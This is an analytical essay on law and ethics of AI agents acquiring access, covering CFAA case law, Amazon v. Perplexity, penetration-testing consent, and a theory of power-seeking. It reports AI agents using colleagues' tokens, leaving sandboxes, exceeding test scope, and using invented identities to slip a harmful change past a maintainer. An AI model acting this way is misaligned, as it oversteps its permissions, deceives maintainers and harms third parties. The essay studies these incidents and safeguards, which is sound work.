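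The third decision is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own login and had permission to search the database, but his department prohibited using it for that purpose. The court reversed his conviction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) summarises the rule as follows. People exceed their authorised access if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files, but not if they obtain permitted information for a bad reason. The court described this as asking whether a gate is up or down. It left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and workplace rules can too.

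In all three cases the account holder was willing, so the courts did not decide what happens when the system owner agrees and the account holder does not. Suppose the company had told Ana that her agent could use any token it found on the machine. Under the reasoning in *Nosal*, permission comes from the employer, so Ben would probably have no complaint under the CFAA, at least about a work account. He could still fairly object to a change made in his name without his knowledge.

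### Kerr's line at the login

Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, proposed a rule that gives the account holder a larger role. Trespass on land depends on shared expectations that are not set out in statute. For example, customers may enter a shop through the front door during opening hours but not through a window at night. Expectations about computers are still forming, and Kerr wanted courts to adopt a sensible rule in the meantime. Under his rule, access is unauthorised if the computer's owner requires authentication and "the access is not by the authenticated user or his agent". Kerr used "agent" in its long-standing legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, so "delegate" is a clearer word here.

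Under Kerr's rule, anyone may read a public web page, since it has no login. A thief who uses a stolen password trespasses, but a husband who pays a bill from his wife's account at her request does not. Nosal's colleagues were collecting information for their own business, not acting for his assistant, so a court could convict them without making the husband's conduct a crime. Ana's agent would also be trespassing, because it is not acting for Ben, even though his token is genuine. If Ben asked the agent to submit a change for him, the same request with the same token would be lawful. Kerr's rule comes closer than *Nosal* to making the account holder's consent matter.

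System owners, however, often choose their account holders carefully. A hospital gives a nurse access to patients' records because it has checked her qualifications and can discipline her. If she lends her login to a cousin who follows her instructions faithfully, the cousin is her delegate, yet the hospital and its patients have good reason to object. A defender of the rule could reply that the nurse never had the power to delegate this work. That is sensible, but it means consulting the hospital's policies to determine who is a delegate, and one reason to draw the line at authentication was to avoid treating policy violations as crimes.

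Delegates also make mistakes and exceed their instructions. Matt Robb let Muse, an AI agent, sell his keyboard, and the agent gave a buyer his address without his knowledge. If every departure from the account holder's instructions made a delegate a trespasser, small misunderstandings could become computer crimes. But the account holder would have little protection if anything done during the errand counted as authorised. The law of agency has dealt with this problem in human delegates for centuries, mainly by asking how they reasonably understood their instructions, but it is unclear how a court would apply that test to a program.

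### The British definition

Section 17 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 defines a person's access to a program or data as unauthorised if they are not entitled to control access of that kind and do not have consent to it from anyone who is.

The definition mentions consent explicitly, but whose consent counts depends on who is entitled to control access. For the company's repository, that is presumably the company. Unless the company has given Ben the power to let others in, his agreement to Ana's agent would not count in a British court, just as the assistant's did not in *Nosal*. A personal email account is less clear. The provider controls its servers, but the account holder seems entitled to decide who reads the messages. On a plain reading of the section, consent from either would be enough, which is close to the rule that Reinhardt wanted.

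The words "of the kind in question" also matter. In *Allison*, a 1999 case, an American Express employee could lawfully open the customer accounts that her employer had assigned to her. She opened others and passed on details that accomplices used to forge cards. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that her access to the other accounts was unauthorised, because permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same type. An American court would first have to decide whether the other accounts were off limits to her in the sense of *Van Buren*. The Supreme Court left open whether a workplace rule alone could put them off limits.

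British law is therefore better suited to cases where a token grants too much access. If the company consented to Ben's nightly job reading code, it did not also consent to the job submitting changes just because the token allows it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first major American dispute over AI agents using other people's websites is between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user. The customer logs in to Amazon, and the Assistant works inside that session. Customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had not and told Perplexity so before Comet's release.

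On October 31, 2025, Kaba wrote to Perplexity's chief executive on Amazon's behalf, accusing the company of refusing to be open about its agent (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. It alleged that Perplexity had deliberately configured the software not to identify the agent's activity, and argued that trespass with code is as unlawful as trespass with a lockpick (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying and a danger to user choice.

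The dispute over whether the Assistant should be identified resembles the difference between impersonation and delegation. Amazon's servers received requests from a customer's browser, and Amazon could not easily tell whether the customer or the Assistant was clicking. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have made this clear. Amazon has a reasonable case for wanting to know, especially if an order goes wrong. But Amazon could also use the label to block the Assistant, so adding it would have given Amazon a veto over what its customers had chosen.

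On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. This was essentially the rule in *Power Ventures*. The order never took effect because courts suspended it during the appeal.

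In the Ninth Circuit the argument moved from authorisation to access. Perplexity said that only its users had accessed Amazon. The panel relied on a description of Comet from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. The Assistant works like this:

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
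2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that the servers were hardly passive if they directed what happened in a private account, and noted that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that the judges did not choose between these comparisons.

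On August 4 the panel cancelled Chesney's order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read that word to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In their view, the customer accesses Amazon with the tool's help, and Perplexity does not access it. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes a further reason, the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could make customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. The claim under California law also failed, although that law defines access more broadly.

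Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle who was using it. The panel's answer was the customer, which fits the fact that the customer starts the task and owns the computer. It fits less well with the fact that Perplexity's servers choose the individual clicks. If a person in another city did the shopping by controlling the customer's computer remotely, the requests to Amazon would still come from the customer's machine, but most people would say that person had been in the account. Where a connection starts is therefore a rather weak guide to who is acting.

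A company can also easily change where its agent runs. JOLT Digest, published by the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, notes that agents increasingly run on their providers' computers, not on the user's. Such an agent connects to the website directly. The August ruling did not overturn *Power Ventures*. The judges distinguished it as a case about authorisation in which the court had assumed that access occurred. So a provider whose servers contact a website after a clear order to stay away may still be liable, even if every customer involved has agreed.

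In *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the ruling as a win for user control and for journalists and researchers who study platforms. McCarthy, a harsh critic of Chesney's order, thought the court had replaced a bad precedent with a better one (*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, was less sure, and asked whether Amazon could now sue its customers if they are the ones who access Amazon. A CFAA claim looks weak, since a customer has a valid login and *Power Ventures* held that breaking terms of use isn't enough. A breach of contract claim looks stronger, since the panel said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

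In an earlier dispute, the Ninth Circuit held that the company hiQ had probably not violated the CFAA by automatically collecting public LinkedIn profiles. But hiQ later lost on the contract claim and agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. No court has found this to be true. If Amazon proved that the servers contact its website, the August ruling would lose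 its factual basis.

The day before, Amazon had started blocking Meta's agent Muse, telling customers that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions the customers had agreed to. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse uses stored credentials without being able to see them. Chesney's finding that customers' permission could not replace Amazon's was only preliminary, and the appeals court cancelled her order without deciding that point. As of late 2026, the Ninth Circuit's rule for a provider that does access the site therefore still comes from *Power Ventures*, which favours the system owner once the owner has clearly objected.

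### When nobody told the agent to use the credential

Perplexity's customers asked for what the Assistant did, but nobody asked Opus 4.6 to use the colleague's token with which it opened a pull request. Computer-misuse offences were written for people and require a human state of mind. The CFAA requires intentional access, even in its provisions on damage, which can punish someone for harm they did not intend. Section 1 of the British Act requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that it is unauthorised.

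An agent may write in its reasoning that a token belongs to somebody else. If the agent is only a tool, that sentence may be useful evidence of what happened, but it doesn't count as anyone's guilty knowledge. A prosecutor would have to show that a person knew, and the obvious candidate is Ana.

If she did not know Ben's token was on the machine, she probably committed no offence in either country. Under the reasoning in Amazon's case, she might count as the person who accessed the repository, but she did not intend to access it without permission. If the agent told her it had found Ben's token and she replied "go ahead", she had both the intention and the knowledge. An approval prompt that she clicked without reading would be a problem for her, because the log would make it look as if she knew about the token.

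A user can't always avoid liability by choosing not to find out what her agent does. The judge in *Nosal* told the jury that it could treat the defendant as knowing a fact if he was aware of a high probability of it and deliberately avoided learning the truth. A user who has seen her agent borrow colleagues' tokens, and who turns off notifications to avoid seeing it happen again, risks being treated as knowing about later uses. Merely writing "do whatever it takes" is careless, which is not enough for either offence.

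Nosal's former colleagues logged in, and the jury convicted him as their accomplice. A person can be an accomplice only if someone else committed the crime. If an AI agent had logged in without anyone telling it to, Nosal would have had no guilty colleague to help. Courts do hold people responsible for acts they carry out through an innocent person or a machine, but only when they wanted the act done.

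In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He had badly misjudged how fast it would copy itself. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, because the prosecution had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. His case differs from that of a developer who trains an agent to write code and finds that it sometimes uses someone else's login, because Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers.

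Developers know that their models sometimes try to get into things that are off limits, since they publish the rates. If a model does this in one completion in 100,000, it will make about 100 attempts over ten million completions, so the developer can be practically certain that some will happen. Knowing this still seems different from intending any one attempt. A construction firm that builds skyscrapers for decades can be nearly certain that some workers will get hurt, but we do not say that it injured them intentionally. We do expect it to provide harnesses and to stop work when somebody reports an unsafe crane.

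Negligence is a more promising basis for a claim than the criminal statutes. A claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and caused damage, but not that anyone wanted the result. The Ninth Circuit expressly left claims of this kind open. A company like Hugging Face, which had to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents and repair the damage, would have obvious costs to claim. Ben's harm may amount to an unpleasant afternoon explaining a change he did not make, and courts are often reluctant to compensate losses that involve no injury or damaged property.

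Published safety reports could also be used against the companies that write them, as evidence that the developer could foresee the behaviour. A developer that never tests can in principle still be liable, since negligence covers what it should have known, but a claimant will find this much harder to prove without the reports. A rule that did not depend on fault would reduce the incentive to avoid testing.

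The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of December 4, 2026, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Such a provision would fill much of the gap, because the people affected would not have to find a human who intended the agent's actions. It would also put the cost on the developer, which can change the model's training. But the developer can't see which tokens are left on a customer's machines. Ana's employer can, and it would have less reason to remove them if someone else always paid. Courts would also have to decide what counts as an action against a third party. Deleting Ben's files clearly would, but submitting a good change under his name without his consent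 might not.

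## Consent in penetration testing

A penetration test is an attack that an organisation commissions on its own systems, or sometimes its own buildings, to find weaknesses before somebody hostile does. A tester and an intruder may do exactly the same things, so you can't tell them apart from a log of their actions. The difference is what the owner agreed to beforehand, which is why testers have developed unusually detailed rules about written consent. Those rules are directly relevant to AI because the agents that broke into strangers' systems in 2026 were mostly taking part in security tests.

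### What the owner signs

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), usually known as SP 800-115, builds a test around a document called the rules of engagement. It settles in advance what the testers may do, so that they don't have to ask again at each step. Suppose Ben's company hires a firm to test its code repository. A document that followed the guide would include:

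- permission from a senior manager, who signs along with the leader of the test team
- the test scope, here the repository and its server, and a list of systems to leave alone, such as payroll
- the methods, dates and hours that the company accepts
- how the testers must handle any data they come across
- whom to call if something goes wrong, and the conditions under which testing stops

In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, this is a broad authorisation, but it has limits. For example, a tester who finds a password for the payroll system has a finding worth reporting but no permission to use the password.

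The guide also allows for covert tests, which senior management approves without the technical staff's knowledge. Some organisations appoint a trusted outsider who can tell the defenders whether they are dealing with a test before they do anything drastic.

Researchers usually refer to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It takes three principles from the ethics of medical research (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. Under the report, consent to one research purpose does not extend to another, and researchers must consider everyone their work may affect, not only the people they are studying. The report does not bind commercial testers, but they can harm bystanders in the same ways.

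### The courthouse in Dallas County

In 2019 Iowa's Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security company Coalfire to test its defences. On the night of September 11, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, were inside the Dallas County Courthouse when an alarm went off. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), six officers checked the two men's authorisation and told them they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and took them to jail. They faced felony charges carrying up to seven years in prison. Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

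The scope of the state's consent was unclear. The two testers say that the Judicial Branch authorised physical tests at five locations and asked for covert entry after hours. The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm hired by the courts to investigate found ambiguous contract language and misunderstandings about testing after business hours. According to another Associated Press report, the state court administration denied having hired anyone for "forced entry into a building", although the contract seemed to outline attempts to break into the courthouse in question. Coalfire acknowledged that the two sides had interpreted the scope differently (KGLO, *Security company issues statement on courthouse break ins*).

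A better contract would have solved that problem, but not the sheriff's, which was that the state had commissioned a test of a building that belonged to the county. The Judicial Branch could consent to an attack on its own records, but it is much less clear that it could consent for the county. Similarly, Ben can waive his own objection to the use of his token, but not his company's.

Leonard's argument about permission does not make the arrests reasonable. The officers on the scene already knew that the men were working for the state, and jailing two contractors is a poor way to settle a disagreement between public bodies. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, the testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), calls the disagreement a "turf war" and says the testers were supposed to keep the job from law enforcement so that the result would be realistic. That would be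 a sensible precaution in most buildings, but the head of local law enforcement also claimed control of this one, so hiding the test from the police meant hiding it from someone whose permission the testers arguably needed.

Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020, according to Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020). The two men sued, and on January 21, 2026, they settled for $600,000. The lawsuit was about the arrest, and no court decided whether the state could give permission for a county building, so the settlement can't quite confirm that their work was authorised, although the men say it does.

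Iowa's chief justice apologised publicly for authorising the tests, according to Security Today's *Justice Apologizes For Iowa Court System Authorizing Security Vulnerability Testing* (2019), and later issued new guidelines for them. DeMercurio and Wynn complain that Iowa then restricted such testing so heavily that real weaknesses will stay hidden. Requiring the county's signature as well would have been much less restrictive.

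### Can an employer agree for its staff?

Ben's company owns its email accounts and can let testers try to get into them. But many tests depend on deceiving the people who use the accounts. In a phishing test, an employer sends its staff a simulated scam email, usually without warning, to see who falls for it.

A company can reasonably argue for keeping a phishing test secret from its employees. If it announces the date, they will be careful that day and it won't learn how they usually behave. Criminals send phishing emails anyway, so one more adds little danger. The company also holds customers' data, and an employee who gives away a password exposes those customers, who didn't agree to that either.

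Two large studies give little support to the further argument that phishing tests teach people to be careful. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training people who had just failed a test did not make them more resilient, and may have made them more susceptible. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied about 19,500 hospital employees and found that trained staff failed only 1.7% less often than untrained staff. Tests can still measure how exposed a company is, but these results make it hard for an employer to claim that it deceived employees for their own benefit.

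The main objection to relying on the employer's consent is that an employer can waive its own complaint about an attack on its accounts, but not an employee's complaint about being lied to. How much the lie matters depends on what it is about. In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy sent its staff a phishing test that promised a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people failed, and the company later apologised. A fake parcel notice would have tested much the same thing without raising employees' hopes of extra money during a pandemic.

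Some tests also use a person's name without that person's knowledge. For *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues sent Indiana University students deceptive emails in their friends' names. Of the students who received one, 72% gave up their university passwords, compared with 16% when the sender was a stranger. Neither the students who were deceived nor the friends they trusted knew they were part of the study. An employer that sends a test in Ben's name without telling him uses him in the same way as those friends. It may be entitled to read his work email, but that doesn't obviously entitle it to use his colleagues' trust in him to deceive them.

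The university's ethics board had allowed the researchers to run the study without the students' prior consent. American rules on human research permitted this on four conditions: the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the participants learn the relevant facts afterwards where appropriate (debriefing). The researchers told the students what had happened and opened an anonymous forum, where some students were furious. Of the 1,731 students involved, 30 complained to the university's support centre and seven demanded that the researchers remove their data.

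Debriefing is valuable because it corrects the false belief, tells people to change a password if they need to, and gives them a chance to object. But it comes too late to be consent. A student who hears about the experiment afterwards and forgives the researchers still never gave them permission. The small number of complaints doesn't show that the others would have agreed, since many annoyed people never write to a support centre.

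An employer can get more meaningful consent by telling new staff that it runs such tests and what it will never use as bait, without saying when the tests will happen. This barely affects the measurement. The consent is still rather weak, because an employee who objects may have to find another job. How the employer uses the results therefore matters too. SP 800-115 recommends using them to improve the organisation's security and not to single out individuals.

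### Flawed changes to Linux

In 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, ran a similar test on people who did not work for them. They wanted to see whether the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, would notice deliberately flawed changes. They submitted three under invented names. By their account, they pointed out the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a change, so that none would reach users.

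The experiment became a scandal in April 2021, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, banned the university from contributing. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. Linux developers then rechecked 435 contributions from the university, work that none of them had agreed to do. Most of the contributions were correct, and 39 needed fixing.

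In their apology, the researchers said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. This is also the argument for undisclosed phishing tests, but it is weaker here because a company's management knows about those tests even if the staff don't, while nobody with authority over Linux knew about this one. The researchers could have approached Linux's senior developers.

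Even permission from the project's leaders might not have been enough, because many maintainers are volunteers or work for other companies, and the leaders can't consent on their behalf to having their time wasted. The university's ethics board had determined that the study was not human research, presumably because it examined a process for reviewing code. The maintainers would have been much harder to overlook under the Menlo Report's broader test, which is based on who could be affected.

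Linux's guidelines now require researchers to get the explicit agreement of any developer they want to experiment on, and to disclose the experiment fully to them. Read strictly, this rules out surprises. But a maintainer could agree that a flawed change may arrive at some point in the next year, and the researchers would lose very little by waiting.

Mythos 5 did something similar when it used invented names to try to get a harmful change past an open-source maintainer. One large difference is that the researchers, unlike the agent, intended to disclose the deception. But the maintainer reviewing the change can't see that difference and hasn't agreed to either deception.

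### Good faith without permission

Much useful security research happens without an invitation, because companies don't always want to hear about their flaws. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn primarily to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

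The policy spares some people from prosecution for access without consent, but it doesn't supply that consent, and the owner can still sue. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, so it wouldn't have helped the two men in Iowa, who in any case had entered a building. A laboratory whose agent left a test and entered a stranger's system would also have trouble relying on the policy. The laboratory was measuring its model and the agent was carrying out its task, so neither was working to find and fix a flaw for the system's owner.

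Companies can give real permission to people they have never met by publishing rules for outside researchers, sometimes with a reward called a bug bounty. In the February 2025 version of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. In return, they may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove that it exists. They must not compromise accounts that aren't theirs, keep data, or deliberately read the contents of communications. The policy doesn't cover systems that other companies, including Anthropic's suppliers, own, operate or control. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, which is a weakness for researchers.

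### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 those rules became the subject of a public argument. Cathedral, a startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, revealed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the test took place under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, and that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and administration.

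Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but not customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to software from its suppliers. It also told the Washington Post that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that "we shut off their access the same day" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, departing from the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done.

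Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice. In a draft report, it argued that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation, thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

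Both companies have something to gain. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and breaking into a famous laboratory advertises them. Anthropic would prefer customers to focus on the researcher's conduct rather than on its payroll data. Their claims are also more compatible than they sound, since a tester can find a serious weakness while breaking the rules of the test.

Anthropic has the better argument about permission if the 2025 wording of its published rules still applied in October, because that wording explicitly excludes suppliers' systems. The exclusion may not settle the matter, because a company can run a supplier's software on its own machines, and the system is then arguably the company's own. Neither side has named the software. But if the suppliers ran it, Anthropic could not consent for them, just as Iowa's courts could not consent for Dallas County, and Anthropic was right to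 exclude their systems.

"Absolute minimum" is also hard for outsiders to assess. One salary record would be enough to prove that the salary records were exposed. The number of records the agents opened, and whether a person reviewed their choices as they went, would be better evidence of Cathedral's restraint than the 12-hour figure. Anthropic's employees also have an interest here, which neither company has said much about. Anthropic could invite strangers to test its systems, but its own rules barred them from reading staff messages.

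### XBOW's forgotten switch

XBOW sells AI agents that test clients' systems with the clients' permission. In July 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack on Hugging Face, XBOW said it had forgotten to switch on its safety guardrails for a laboratory test seven months earlier. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that the agent got into a system, took credentials from it, and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace and probe its Amazon cloud accounts.

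The credentials may have belonged to people or to programs, and it is not public what the target had agreed to. But permission to attack one system would not ordinarily extend to everything its credentials open. A Slack workspace contains the conversations of people who may have nothing to do with the test, on servers owned by another company. A human tester who found such a credential would be expected to stop and phone the client. Without its guardrails, XBOW's agent did not do this, so the limits of the test depended on somebody remembering to turn the guardrails on.

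### What Anthropic asks of evaluation partners

Outside companies and institutes run many of the security tests on new models, often with the developer's usual filters against hacking turned off. After the three incidents that it disclosed in July and the one at AISI, Anthropic paused these external tests and drew up conditions for resuming them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the following:

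- Run tests in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation. The only outside connection should be to the model itself.
- Before the real test, have the model try to escape the sandbox under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope.
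- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and end the run if it leaves the scope.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work out with the partner whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. It says it follows the same practices internally. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that in October Anthropic also cut live web access for internal evaluations, after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions.

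These are recognisably rules of engagement, with a scope, a means of supervision and a way to stop. The requirement that the task be solvable is particular to AI. A human tester who can't get in can report that and still get paid, but the agents in OpenAI's and AISI's tests went furthest outside their limits when they had little or no legitimate way to complete the task.

The list includes no duty to tell outsiders when a model has reached their systems or credentials, whereas a commercial contract would name people to call. Anthropic notified the organisations it could contact after its own incidents, but it would be better to have a partner promise this before a test than to rely on the partner's good sense afterwards.

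### A limit in the prompt and a limit in the network

Written limits let people state what they mean, including rules that no firewall can enforce, such as "You may read this database to prove that you got in, but do not open anyone's messages." But a model can misread the instruction, forget it or decide that it doesn't apply. According to Axios, AISI found that every model in one set of its security tests sometimes took actions that were out of scope or explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

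A network limit works regardless of the model's judgment. When the security company Sophos ran an agent on one of its own working networks, it strictly controlled the traffic in and out and chose an older network that was separate from most of its critical systems. Sophos owned the network, so it could also authorize the test itself, which removes most of the difficulty of getting consent.

But network limits also fail, as they did in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July and in OpenAI's sandbox. It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of limit, provided they don't fail together.

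Suppose a model ignores its written limits in one run out of 100, and someone accidentally leaves the network open in one run out of 1,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen in one run out of 100,000. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, so these invented rates would produce between one and two escapes on average.

In the July incidents, the prompts undermined that independence. The statement that the model had no internet access was true only while the network was sealed, so it became false just when a written limit was needed. Anthropic now asks partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction applies even if someone has made a mistake with the network.

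Neither limit gives much protection to an account holder inside the boundary. If Ben's company runs a testing agent on its own network, the agent can reach his old token, and the network will carry any request the agent makes with it. The company can write a rule about staff credentials, which a careful tester would insist on, or it can find and revoke the token before the test starts.

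## Whether acquiring access is evidence of power-seeking

If a testing agent did pick up Ben's old token, one could see it as a careless shortcut or as an early sign of something much worse. In AI safety, power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or influence because they are useful for many goals. Researchers worry about it because people might be unable to correct or stop an agent that had gathered enough of them, even if its goal was harmless. The case for seeing the incidents of 2026 as power-seeking has five steps:

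1. Access to accounts and systems helps with a great many goals.
2. Capable agents tend to take what helps with their goals.
3. So capable agents tend to take access, whatever their goals are.
4. Agents took access that nobody had given them.
5. So those agents have a general tendency to seek power.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is less certain, since most office workers could get more done with their colleagues' passwords but don't use them. The fourth is documented. But even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent with no general tendency to seek power might have done the same thing. The strength of the evidence depends on how much less likely such an agent would have been to do it.

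How strongly acquiring access suggests power-seeking depends heavily on the circumstances, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one agent in 20 has a general tendency to gather access. When a task is otherwise impossible, 90% of these agents use a token they find, and so do 60% of the others, which aim only to finish the task. Seeing an agent use the token then raises the probability that it has the tendency from 5% to about 7%. Now suppose the agent takes the token after it has finished the task. If 30% of agents with the tendency do this and 1% of the others do, the probability rises from 5% to about 61%.

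### A formal definition of power

The best-known attempt to put the second premise on a firm footing is mathematical. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, were responding to a dispute over whether fears of power-seeking machines merely project human urges onto software. They model an agent as moving between states of the world. A reward function R gives each state a number, and stands for a goal. The power of a state s is

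POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, where reward at each step counts γ times as much as reward at the step before (γ is between 0 and 1). The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. E is the average over reward functions drawn at random, and the fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. POWER therefore measures how well an agent could do from a given position across a range of possible goals.

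Suppose Ana's agent can either report that it lacks access or pick up Ben's token. If it reports, the change stays unsubmitted. If it takes the token, it can either submit the change or copy the code elsewhere. Each of these three outcomes is final. If the reward of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average reward is 1/2 for a single outcome and 2/3 for the better of two. These are the POWER values of reporting and of holding the token. If the token allowed nine outcomes, the POWER value of holding it would be 9/10.

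In this theory, one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Taking the token therefore seeks power. It is also optimal for two thirds of the reward functions, at least for an agent that cares only about where it ends up, because each of the three outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward and two of them require the token.

Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version of this. Roughly, if the possibilities after one action include a copy of those after another, plus some more, then most reward functions favour the action with more possibilities. This covers many environments where somebody can shut the agent down, since shutdown leaves it only one outcome. The proof doesn't assume the agent has anything like a human urge, so it answers the complaint about projection.

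### From optimal agents to real ones

The theorem covers optimal policies, which always choose the best available action for a given reward function. Language models are not optimal in this sense. They do roughly what their training reinforced, which may include handing back an access token that would have been useful. Turner and colleagues leave extending the result to learned policies for future work, and make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

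Developers also don't draw goals at random. If training had made Ana's agent assign zero reward to any outcome it reached with somebody else's token, the token would be worth nothing to it, and it would report its lack of access. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the choice of distribution, and that some distributions even make shutdown the most powerful state. But real agents aren't necessarily safer than the theorem suggests. If training rewards finished tasks regardless of how the agent finishes them, it favours using the token more strongly than a random draw of goals would.

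Another problem is that the definition ignores permission. Ana's agent would gain the same amount of POWER whether Ben gave it the token or it took the token without asking. An agent that asks for a login is also seeking power by this definition, so the definition can't identify misconduct.

The theorem is also a poor diagnostic test, because if nearly every goal favours taking the token, an agent's taking it reveals almost nothing about its goal. A defender of the argument could reply that the goal doesn't matter, since an agent that cares only about finishing spreadsheets may still end up with the administrator's password. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously as a warning about what capable agents might do, but it doesn't show that an agent that has used one token will go on to gather more.

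### Using access, keeping it and wanting it

An agent might use Ben's token to submit one change and then have no further use for it. It might keep a copy in case the token is useful later, or collect other tokens for the same reason. Or it might pursue access for its own sake. Only keeping the token and collecting others fit the definition of power-seeking exactly, but an agent that wanted access for its own sake would be at least as worrying.

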